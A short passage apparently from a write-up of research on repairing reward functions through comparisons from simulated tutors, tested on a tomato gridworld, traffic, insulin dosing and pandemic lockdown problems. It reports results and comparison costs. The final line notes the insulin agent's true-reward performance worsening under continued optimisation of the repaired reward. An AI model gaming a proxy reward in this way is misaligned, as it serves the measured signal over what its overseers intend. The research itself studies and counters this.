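The experiments covered the tomato problem, motorway traffic, insulin doses for diabetes and lockdown rules in a pandemic, all with simulated tutors. After two rounds of repair, the policies were better than those from every other method on three of the problems, and in traffic control, learning a reward from scratch did equally well. By the end, repair matched or beat every other method on all four.

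Even with this saving, each round took many comparisons, with 361 for the tomatoes and for traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. The pandemic figure comes from comparing each of 79 trajectories from one policy with each of 79 from the other. Even at five seconds per comparison, a person would need almost nine hours for one pandemic round, in which each trajectory covers 192 decisions.

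For insulin, the agent's results under the true reward eventually got worse when the researchers kept training it on the repaired reward.
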